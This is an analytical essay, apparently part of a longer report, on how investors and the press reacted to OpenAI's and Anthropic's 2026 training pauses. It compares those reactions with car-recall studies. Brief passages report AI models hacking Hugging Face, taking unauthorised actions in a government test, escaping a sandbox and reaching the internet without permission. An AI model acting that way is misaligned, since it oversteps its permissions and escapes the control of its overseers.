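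Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose a carmaker recalls a model after ten crashes but before the regulator intervenes. Chen and colleagues would call the recall passive because people had already reported accidents, but researchers who study cars often call it voluntary because nobody forced the company to act. Acting first looks better under that looser definition, since Gao, Xie and colleagues found that in 105 American car recalls from 2005 to 2012, shares fell further when the regulator had started the recall. Older studies of government-ordered recalls disagree with one another.

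In the meta-analysis *From Product Recalls to Recovery*, Sikdar (2024) found that voluntary recalls typically drew negative reactions. The reactions were milder in countries whose cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty, and harsher in countries that accept steep hierarchies or put more weight on the long term. China scores high on both acceptance of hierarchy and long-term focus in the usual rankings, so this pattern is hard to reconcile with what Zhao and colleagues found there.

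### Does caution pay in the end?

The findings most favorable to voluntary action come from a study that followed share prices for longer. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, examined 280 American car recalls from 2005 to 2015. In the five days around the announcement, shares fell by an abnormal 0.69%, and it made no difference whether the company had acted voluntarily. Over the longer term, larger recalls did more damage, but the damage was smaller when the company had started the recall itself and when it went on to repair more of the vehicles.

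Brand-image advertising also deepened the immediate fall in firm value after a recall but reduced the long-term loss, while advertising that promoted discounts did the reverse. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary of the study, concludes that companies should do the right thing because it is best for both shareholders and consumers.

The evidence does not justify that much confidence. Carmakers that volunteer for recalls may be better managed, so their shares might have recovered faster anyway. Long-term returns are also much harder to measure than short-term ones. If a researcher's estimate of a share's normal daily return is wrong by 0.02 percentage points, the error adds up to only 0.06 points over three days but 5 points over a year of 250 trading days, which is several times the effect of a typical recall.

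The long-term result is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind event studies. If prices reflected new information immediately, the eventual benefit of a voluntary recall would appear in the first few days. Either investors underrate voluntary action at first, or the long-term estimate is wrong. Even if the benefit is real, it may come too late to help a manager whose board is watching this week's share price.

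### What the act reveals

Managers often know about a danger long before investors do. Gao and colleagues note that companies often anticipate a recall months or years before they announce it. In American data on recalls of food, drugs and medical products, Astvansh and colleagues found that companies took an average of 61 days, and as many as 895, to recall a product after learning of a possible defect. When a company announces a recall, its share price therefore reflects both the cost of the recall and investors' revised opinion of the rest of the company.

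The second effect can go either way. Zhao and colleagues argue that a company with a small defect can afford to fix every unit, so it recalls them willingly, while a company with a serious and widespread defect cannot fix them all profitably, so it keeps quiet until a regulator steps in. On this view, an early recall is good news because it suggests the defect is small. Chen and colleagues assume instead that a company would recall early only if the defect were large. Both arguments are coherent, and which one investors believe depends on what they think companies normally do.

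What the company and others say about a recall can help investors decide how to read it. Sikdar studied 120 recalls in eight countries and found that an apology generally softened the fall in the share price, especially when the recall was severe. Astvansh and colleagues summarise a study of 94 American recalls in which more online comment made the fall worse and the company's participation in the discussion made it smaller. However, companies choose whether to apologise or join in, and those with a good explanation may be the most willing to do so.

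### The cost of going first

Investors also judge a recall by what other companies have done recently. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. The average cluster lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first recall in a cluster drew a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than those that followed. The advantage of following shrank as time passed, and the penalty for going first was larger after a longer quiet period.

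This gives a company that has found a defect a reason to wait for someone else to act first. Fear of how investors will react may also slow recalls in other ways. According to strategy+business, a management magazine, researchers found that companies took longer to make preventive recalls than reactive ones, partly because investors often treat a preventive recall as an admission of guilt. *Before It's Too Late* uses a mathematical model of a profit-maximising manufacturer and finds that a company is more inclined to consider delaying a recall when media exposure would hurt its sales more.

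If investors react to AI delays as they do to car recalls, OpenAI's pause in September 2026 made Anthropic's delay in November less costly to the company. The two were about two months apart, longer than a typical cluster of car recalls. But AI delays are much rarer than recalls, so investors may remember one for longer.

### Three readings of an AI delay

When a company recalls a product, investors know it has a defect and have only to guess how bad it is. A delay at an AI company is more ambiguous. Investors might conclude that the company's models have a dangerous flaw, or that its next model is unusually capable, which would give the company a reason to handle it carefully and investors a reason to want shares. They might also conclude that the company is far enough ahead, or rich enough, to wait.

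| What investors conclude | The company's shares | Rivals' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Its models have a defect | Fall by more than the delay itself costs | Rise if only this company has the defect, fall if others may share it |
| Its next model is unusually capable | Rise if investors expect the company to sell it later, fall if they expect it to stay locked away | Fall, because rivals look further behind |
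| It can afford to wait | Change little, or rise | Fall if it has a technical lead, change little if it merely has money |

Recall research offers some guide to the effect on rivals. The review by Astvansh and colleagues lists damage to rivals' share prices among the field's likely general findings. In one study of 105 major car recalls, rivals suffered more when the recalling company had a better reliability record, presumably because investors worried that other companies' cars had defects too. A delay by an AI company with a reputation for caution could frighten investors in the whole industry for the same reason.

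How a delay affects an AI company's share price depends on how investors explain it. In a hypothetical example, a delay costs the company 2% of its value in lost or postponed profit. If investors were sure the delay revealed a defect, they would take off another 6%, for a total fall of 8%. If they were sure it revealed a very capable model, they would add 5%, for a net rise of 3%. If they were sure the company could afford to wait, they would add 2%, and the price would not change.

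In practice, investors are unsure which reading is right. If they assign these readings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the shares fall by 3.1%. If a persuasive article changes the probabilities to 20%, 50% and 30%, the shares fall by only 0.1%, even though the company has done the same thing.

Companies therefore have reason to promote the flattering readings, and investors have reason to discount what they say. Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay counts against the defect reading, but a company with a defect would want investors to believe the same thing. Anthropic went beyond statements by moving staff to safety work, but a company with a serious defect might do the same. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones would find it harder to send. Outside testers can examine a finished model that a company is holding back, and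 their results would help investors tell a flaw from a breakthrough. When a company delays pretraining, there is no new model to test, so investors depend more on the company's account and on commentators' interpretations of it.

A company may also have to explain itself more than once. In a study of 378 large car recalls that Astvansh and colleagues summarise, investors punished carmakers more for splitting the affected vehicles among several recalls than for announcing them all together. If Anthropic extended its delay, that would be fresh news, and investors who had accepted the first explanation might start to suspect a defect.

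## How markets reacted to the AI slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. Between those pauses, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic delayed a training run in November. Only Anthropic was publicly traded when it acted, so evidence of how investors reacted to OpenAI's pauses has to come from other companies' shares and from OpenAI's own attempts to raise money.

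### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. A second worry followed on 7 August. OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI uses that label for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, 2026). OpenAI's safety policy required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

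On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. New monitoring systems used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work they monitored, and OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Deutscher thought the extra computing might eventually force the company to raise its prices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

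Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic, which was also private at the time, had similarly paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features.

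OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model reached the internet without authorisation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

It is hard to say whether outside pressure threatened any of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a pause, two weeks long in OpenAI's case, only after taking it, so investors had no chance to get either one shortened. OpenAI's hold on its largest run was still in force in August but had no end date. The company had said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. A company can end a hold like that whenever it decides the evidence is good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether it has met its original standard or relaxed it.

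The journalist Heath (2026) wrote in August that it would be easy to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company had done what OpenAI did. The share prices of OpenAI's partners are a poor test of that guess. Microsoft, for example, has so many other businesses that two weeks of lost training at OpenAI would barely affect its profits. Suppliers depend more on AI, but their shares respond to orders, which a short pause need not change. *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026) reported one such order on 24 September, during OpenAI's second pause. Investors still valued AI companies' spending on computing power, although the customer, Anthropic, was not the company that had paused.

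### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI struggled to raise money that autumn, though the pauses may not have been the cause. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI began the round in September hoping for $30 billion, on terms that would value it at $1.4 trillion or more. Demand fell short, so it lowered its target to up to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

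The reported reasons are financial. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that investors worried most about OpenAI's valuation, and next about its ability to raise cash. Anthropic's share sale added to the worry about valuation. It valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of $2 trillion, which made OpenAI's price look high. But Anthropic's price cannot have started OpenAI's trouble, because *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described a shortfall as early as 2 November, more than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

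The pauses could have contributed indirectly, since extra monitoring costs money and a delayed model earns no revenue until its release. But this is only a guess, and a company seeking to raise $30 billion at one of the highest valuations in history could have had the same difficulty without any pauses.

Private investors sometimes object to how AI companies talk about danger. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his public warnings. Another Anthropic investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Amodei later published two essays calling for a slowdown.

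### The sell-off of 14 September

The first of those essays appeared on Saturday 12 September. In it Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly supported the call. On Sunday, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected chip shares to fall when trading resumed, but only briefly, because demand for chips and computing power still exceeded supply.

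Chip shares did fall on Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, gives these prices from the late morning:

| | Change on the morning of 14 September |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip shares) | Down almost 6% |
| Intel, AMD, Marvell | Down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
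| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Up almost 2% |

The companies at the bottom of the table did not fall, which suggests that investors had not simply turned against AI. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the broker D.A. Davidson, explained the split through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do the spending, and chipmakers receive much of it. Luria argued that if AI stopped improving so fast, the big technology companies could stop building data centres and rely on the ones they had.

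Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $80 billion of it on data centres, including $40 billion on chips, which leaves $20 billion. If it halves its data-centre spending, it has $60 billion left, while its chip suppliers lose $20 billion in sales. The gain lasts only as long as customers keep paying for the company's existing capacity. Luria thought they would, and pointed to Amazon, whose cash flow surged when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

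Some share price moves fit this account badly. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, fell less than Intel, which depends less on AI chips. Amazon's shares fell even though it is one of the largest builders of data centres.

### Luria and Ives on whether the slowdown was real

Luria did not believe that a slowdown had begun, because the companies had not announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," Luria told *Fortune*. Luria thought the companies would either all race or all agree to slow.

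Dan Ives, another well-known technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger even if OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down. He expected software companies, Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up. Ives added that China was not slowing down either, and Roytburg notes that the Chinese company Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

A large drop in chip shares is compatible with most investors expecting the race to continue, because investors did not need to think a slowdown likely in order to sell. In a hypothetical case where a real slowdown would take 40% off the value of chip shares, a rise of 15 percentage points in its perceived probability would be enough to cause a 6% fall. Investors would have had little reason to sell, however, if they had all agreed with Luria that nothing had changed, or with Ives that others would keep buying chips.

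The two analysts' arguments also have different implications for a company deciding how cautious to be. An executive who believes Ives will expect each week of delay to help competitors. Luria's account is more reassuring, because it implies that some of the richest companies in the industry would profit if everybody slowed down together, but it gives no company a reason to slow down first.

### From the morning to the close

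The fall of almost 6% was a morning figure for one group of shares, and the market was calmer by the close. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, was down 1% at one point. It closed down 0.56%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 1.67%, while communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, so the split between the two groups lasted until the close.

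Investors had other worries that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel in the morning, after attacks in the Middle East, and settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%. The previous Friday's inflation figures had been high, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%.

Expensive oil and higher interest rates could easily explain a half-percent fall in the whole market. They are a less obvious explanation for why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, so that split is better evidence of a reaction to Amodei's essay than the overall fall is. But higher bond yields could have caused the split on their own. Companies borrow to build data centres and may build fewer when borrowing becomes more expensive, which could hurt chipmakers more than their customers.

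Bloomberg's Sunday report may have added to the selling. A trader who reads that chip shares will probably fall on Monday has a reason to sell early, whatever they think of AI safety.

The sell-off had little to reverse, since Amodei had mostly asked companies and governments to act in the future. Anthropic committed to only one step by itself, bringing in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Amodei, it had begun working with them by the end of November. The fall in chip shares also did not deter OpenAI from pausing training six days later. OpenAI was responding to an incident, but its pause is still evidence against the idea that no company would stop unless all of them did.

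### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

Anthropic's shares were volatile well before the company announced its delay. The company sold them at $83 each, and they opened on 19 November at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at a price that valued the company at $1.75 trillion, but three trading days later they were below $83.

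| Date | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close |
| 23 November | $87.64 | Close |
| 24 November | $80.02 | Early trading |
| Week of 23 November | $73.85 | Lowest price |
| 27 November | About $91.85 | Close, worked out from the next day's rise |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close on the day of the announcement |
| 1 December | About $110 | Midday |
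| 2 December | $113.18 | Mid-afternoon |
| 3 December | $123.18 | Highest price that day |

*Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) collected explanations for the early fall, none of them related to safety. Market reports attributed the fall to worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran, and Nvidia's shares were down 7% the same morning. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst who owned Anthropic shares, planned to sell them because Jensen Huang was returning as Nvidia's chief executive. Moorhead expected Huang to promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and thought that would hurt Anthropic.

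Analysts at brokers were more optimistic. Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush began covering the company with favourable ratings and price targets of $135, $150 and $120, respectively. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quoted an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were only now working out what the shares were worth.

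### The announcement of 30 November

Amodei announced the delay on the morning of Monday 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* at about 9:07 a.m. New York time, some 20 minutes before trading began. Anthropic planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and make it harder to steal its next model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

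Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.9%, above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian told clients the delay should have no "material impacts" on revenue. Anthropic had delayed things before, so investors already expected short delays. Arounian added that the view could change if the company extended its delays.

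That comment comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), which also reports that on 1 December at least a dozen analysts rated the shares "buy", three were neutral and none recommended selling. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird had just joined the optimists with a price target 13% above the market price. He thought investors were "too bearish" about AI and mentioned Anthropic's popularity with business customers and the rapid adoption of its models.

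These ratings are weak evidence that analysts approve of caution. Oliver's reasons are about sales, and the three brokers named above published their ratings six days before the delay. A "buy" rating can also mean that an analyst thinks the delay hardly matters. Arounian's note is the most useful because it addresses the delay directly and describes what would change the forecast.

As of 5 December the delay was still in force, but it had been public for only a few days. Anthropic had said it would decide in January whether it had made enough progress to begin training.

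### Did the delay raise the share price?

There are several reasons to doubt that the safety delay caused the 15.9% rise that followed it, though the rise could be used to argue that investors reward caution.

One problem is that Anthropic's shares had traded for only six sessions, and an event study needs months of prices to establish how a share normally behaves. In those sessions the shares had lost nearly 10% over two days and opened another day 9% down. AiSeek reports that they rose on Monday for the third session in a row, and cites CNBC as saying it was their second double-digit gain in a row. The market was closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving, so the recovery must have begun on Wednesday 25 November, before Amodei published anything. On 2 December the shares climbed 6.1% during the day, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Climbs 6.1% Intraday With No Company News to Explain It* (2026)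 found no company news behind the move.

If Anthropic's shares typically moved 8% a day without a particular cause, which is a rough guess from those swings, then Monday's rise was about twice the usual noise. That is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 7% rise at the opening was smaller than an ordinary day's movement. Six sessions are too few to estimate the noise well, so even Monday's borderline result is unreliable.

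The timing also makes it harder to attribute the gain to the delay. The news came out before trading began, so the opening price should have reflected much of the enthusiasm of investors who thought the delay was good for Anthropic. But more than half of the day's gain came later. Some investors may have needed time to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words that also contained a plan for regulating the industry, and others may have been reacting to something else.

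Investors also had other news to react to besides the delay. Over the weekend, Nolan reports, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown. By Monday investors also expected the company to make a cybersecurity announcement. Those who took the rumours seriously may have bought the shares because they decided Anthropic's models were more capable than they had thought. The subject was still in the news on 3 December, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) linked the record price to the debate over new forms of encryption. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* (2026) put that day's rise at about 9%, more than the shares had gained at the opening on the day of the delay.

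New analyst ratings may also have helped. Monday was the first trading day after the ten-day minimum quiet period for analysts at Anthropic's underwriters, although they may have followed custom and waited longer. Moadel had named three brokers with ratings on 24 November, and by 1 December there were at least 15. If several of the new ratings came out on Monday morning, they could have lifted the shares whatever Amodei had written.

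### The delay in the prospectus

Investors should react only to new information, and some of Amodei's announcement was already public. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) put the delay in its headline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training to protect its model weights from theft, and that it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and affect revenue.

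The two delays are probably different, although both postponed pretraining and both were partly meant to protect weights. In October, Anthropic described a delay of more than a month that had already happened. The delay Amodei announced moved a training run from November to January, and a run due to start in November could not already have been a month late in October. The earlier delay may have been part of the summer pauses, when Anthropic moved pretraining researchers to security work. Anthropic may also have postponed the same model twice, in which case its total delay was longer than six weeks.

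Readers of the prospectus already knew that Anthropic sometimes starts training late for security reasons. Amodei had also told investors this on the day the shares began trading. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him comparing AI development to a car that can do 200 miles an hour: "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour". This supports Arounian's view that the share price already reflected short delays.

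Investors who had read the prospectus as Mowshowitz did, to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, learned in November that it would. They did not sell enough shares to push the price down.

The delay is therefore unlikely to have badly damaged Anthropic's share price. If it had cut the price by 10%, other news would have had to raise it by nearly 29% on the same day to produce the rise that occurred. The delay could have lowered the price by 1% or 2%, or raised it. Anthropic was worth about $1.65 trillion at Friday's close, so even a 1% loss, which would be too small to detect, would have cost its shareholders more than $16 billion.

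### Why a long delay would be different

Investors had no obvious reason to panic over a six-week delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and customers will notice the delay only if the next model arrives late and a competitor has something better by then.

The cost of a delay may therefore rise faster than its length. Suppose a company's models are three months ahead of its nearest rival's. The company would still be ahead after a six-week delay, but after six months it would be three months behind, and customers who wanted the best model would have begun to leave. The longer delay is about four times the length of the shorter one, but it might cost the company a large part of its business, while the shorter one might cost almost nothing.

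Anthropic's finances would make this worse. EconoTimes reports revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, somewhat more than Mowshowitz's estimate. The commitments equal about 20 years of revenue at that rate. Investors who value the company at more than $1.5 trillion are counting on very fast growth, and they probably expect much of it to come from new models. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, at the core of the business plan. If each model speeds up work on the next, a long delay to one also delays every later model.

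A calm market is also hard to interpret. Suppose investors think that keeping a delay would cost a company 1% of its value and are 90% sure the company will keep it. The shares should fall by 0.9%. If another delay would cost 30%, but investors see only a 3% chance that the company will go through with it, the shares should also fall by 0.9%. An observer who saw only the prices might conclude that investors expected both delays to cost little, when they actually thought the second would be very expensive and was unlikely to happen.

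The 2026 delays were also ones that companies were willing to make. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each, and Anthropic's longest announced delay lasted only weeks. Nobody has seen how investors respond when a leading AI company stops for a year, let alone for the many years Lifland thinks it would take to make the risks very small.

On the morning of 14 September, investors briefly had to consider a long slowdown across the whole industry. Chipmakers lost several percent of their value and some of their largest customers gained. This is the closest markets have come to pricing a long slowdown, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to an AI developer that stopped alone, because its competitors would keep buying chips and training models.

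Anthropic's review in January could provide better evidence. By the middle of that month, its shares will have traded for about 40 sessions, far fewer than researchers prefer but enough for a more credible estimate of how the shares normally move. If Anthropic extends the delay, Arounian and other analysts will have to decide whether they still consider it short.

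## How press coverage frames caution and moves boards

Although the directors of an AI company know more about its safety decisions than any reporter does, they also read the news, as do the investors, customers and officials whose support the company needs. In 2026, journalists and commentators explained AI companies' pauses in at least five ways, and what people want a company to do next depends on which explanation they accept.

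| Explanation of a pause | Evidence that would support it | What people who accept it would want next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Staff and computing power move to safety work, and the pause ends when test results improve | Keep the pause until the results are good enough |
| Marketing | The company advertises a danger, lets nobody outside check it, and soon sells the product anyway | Let outsiders test the model, or release it |
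| Cover for a business problem | The pause begins and ends with a shortage of money, chips or technical progress | Admit the problem and fix it |
| Attempt to capture regulation | The rules the company proposes would burden newcomers more than the company | Slow down alone and stop lobbying |
| Sign of weakness | Customers, staff or investors leave for rivals | Shorten the pause, or launch something |

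More than one explanation can be true. A company may be short of chips and also have a model its own staff don't trust.

### Safety measure or alarm

The companies called their pauses safety measures, and some of the press agreed. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. 杨 (Yang)'s *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI keeps its frontier training paused"), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that the company was moving many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. This shift supports the safety explanation, although the information came from OpenAI.

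Other reporters made the same pause sound more frightening or more routine. Harrison Dupré's (2026) headline was "OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging". In Deutscher's headline, cybersecurity concerns had led OpenAI to pause "some AI training runs". Someone who saw only the first headline might think OpenAI was facing an emergency. Yang reports that Sam Altman denied this, saying that the company had acted on a series of research findings and that nobody should take the pause as a sign of imminent disaster.

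Alarmed coverage can make a voluntary pause look inadequate. After the heads of several AI companies called on the same day for limits, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argued in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are building. A reader persuaded by this would not be much reassured by a company's promise to restrain itself and would want a government to restrain it.

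### A paused release that was a delayed start

A small change in wording can make one decision look like another. When Anthropic postponed its training run to January, *Fortune*'s headline for search engines and social media was "Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model". The headline on the article itself omitted the word "release". Nolan correctly reported in the article that Anthropic had pushed back training, but also described the company as slowing the release.

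Anthropic had no finished model to release, so it gave up no immediate sales, and the shared headline made the decision sound more expensive than it was. The headline could also mislead readers about whether Anthropic keeps its word. A reader who thinks the model is ready will expect to use it in January. If Anthropic only starts training then, as it said it would, that reader may conclude that the company has extended the delay.

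*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) uses "slips", a verb people usually apply to projects running late, so a reader could mistake a deliberate delay for a missed deadline. Rojas avoided this confusion by explaining that the delay affected a future generation of models and left the current ones on sale.

Reporters also left out different parts of the story. In *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, Semblen, a website that compares news coverage, examined 27 articles and posts from 24 sources. It lists eight outlets that mentioned the rise in Anthropic's shares and seven that did not. Only four are listed as reporting Amodei's suggestion that governments should be able to block risky training or releases, and all four left out the share price. Many readers therefore read about either the share price or the policy suggestion, but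 not both.

The comparison is limited because it covers only one event over two days. Semblen is also inconsistent, crediting Fox Business in its summary with reporting the government power but omitting it from its list of four outlets. A sound content analysis would draw stories at random from many months and have at least two people classify each one separately. Semblen's figures on reach are still useful. Only 23 of the 173 national, international, partisan and wire-service sites it tracks carried the story, so much of the public may never have seen any account of the delay.

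### The marketing explanation since GPT-2

The suspicion that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous dates back to at least February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam or fake news. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

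The outcome did not settle the argument. One would expect OpenAI to see little misuse if it had exaggerated, but also if nine months had given other people time to prepare or if misuse had happened where OpenAI could not see it.

The dispute returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. These organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Hacking ability is easier to check than the danger of fluent text, since testers can count the systems a model breaks into. But withholding the model from everyone would have been a clearer sacrifice, because under the restriction some organisations got access and the rest learned that Anthropic had something they might want.

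In June the Chinese technology site TMTPost accused Anthropic of crying wolf in *Anthropic“狼来了”*. It pointed out that the company had filed to go public, called for a halt and launched something new within ten days, and added in the headline that whoever calls for a halt runs fastest. The timing is awkward for Anthropic but does not prove it was insincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down together and still keep racing until the others agree.

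A real pause is expensive because it idles staff and chips, so marketing is a more plausible explanation for a warning, which costs little, than for a pause. But the marketing explanation can make a real pause easier to abandon, because people who always thought it was a publicity stunt will not feel betrayed when it ends early.

### OpenAI's pause and its shortage of computing power

Companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A pause in training can therefore free computing power that a company needs elsewhere, so outsiders have reason to suspect that a safety pause is really a response to a shortage.

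On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) described a "double-pause" at OpenAI in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The company had already stopped some training runs, and Altman had told staff that it might coordinate a wider slowdown with its rivals. Separately, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. Siddiqui did not claim that either pause caused the other, but the headline encouraged doubts about OpenAI's motives.

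The dates make the suspicion less plausible, at least for the first pause. Siddiqui attributes the shortage to heavy use of the Astra models, and OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it paused training that summer. The shortage could have made OpenAI less eager to resume its largest run, which was still on hold in mid-August. The timing of the September pause fits the suspicion better, since it came nine days after Siddiqui's article, but that pause also followed a specific security incident.

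OpenAI's records of how it used its chips could show whether a shortage motivated the pause. The shortage would look like a motive if the company had moved chips from training to ChatGPT and then reopened Pro subscriptions, but not if the chips had stood idle or gone to safety tests. OpenAI's new monitoring systems also used considerable computing power, which makes the pause a less attractive way to relieve a shortage.

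A broader version of the charge is that the whole industry needed a break. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation in September, suggested that overstretched companies could use a slowdown to concentrate on profits. It said they had spent enormous sums and good training data was becoming harder to find. It added that a coordinated pause "could be a convenient public reason for a plateau" in performance.

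The plateau part of this argument fits 2026 badly. Siddiqui described OpenAI's newly launched GPT-6 Astra as a major leap, and Altman said AI was improving faster than OpenAI's researchers had expected. Altman had an interest in saying so, but customers could try Astra for themselves. The financial part is more plausible, since AI companies did need money, but needing money is not clearly a reason to pause, because investors also want new products.

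### David Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House and is its former AI czar, has promoted the regulatory capture explanation most persistently. The dispute became prominent in October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that people should stop pretending AI cannot threaten humanity. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarized it as a claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to influence government.

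Sacks gave a fuller argument on a podcast in March 2026, which MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted. He said Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission before releasing a new model or selling AI chips. He argued that such a system would favour big companies and keep newcomers out. Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have ideological motives, but still called the policy a form of capture.

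This version of the accusation concerns a rule's effects, so evidence of sincerity does not refute it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of weighing corporate claims and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. That answers the accusation of fear-mongering, but sincere people can still propose rules that protect their own company.

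A better test is whom a proposed rule would cover. A draft bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October, treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

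A fixed threshold could have that effect. Suppose a start-up can afford 10²⁴ operations today and that number doubles every year. It would cross the threshold in a little over three years, even if the leading companies had moved much further ahead. The charge would be weaker if Anthropic accepted a threshold that rises with the frontier, and stronger if it resisted one without a good safety reason.

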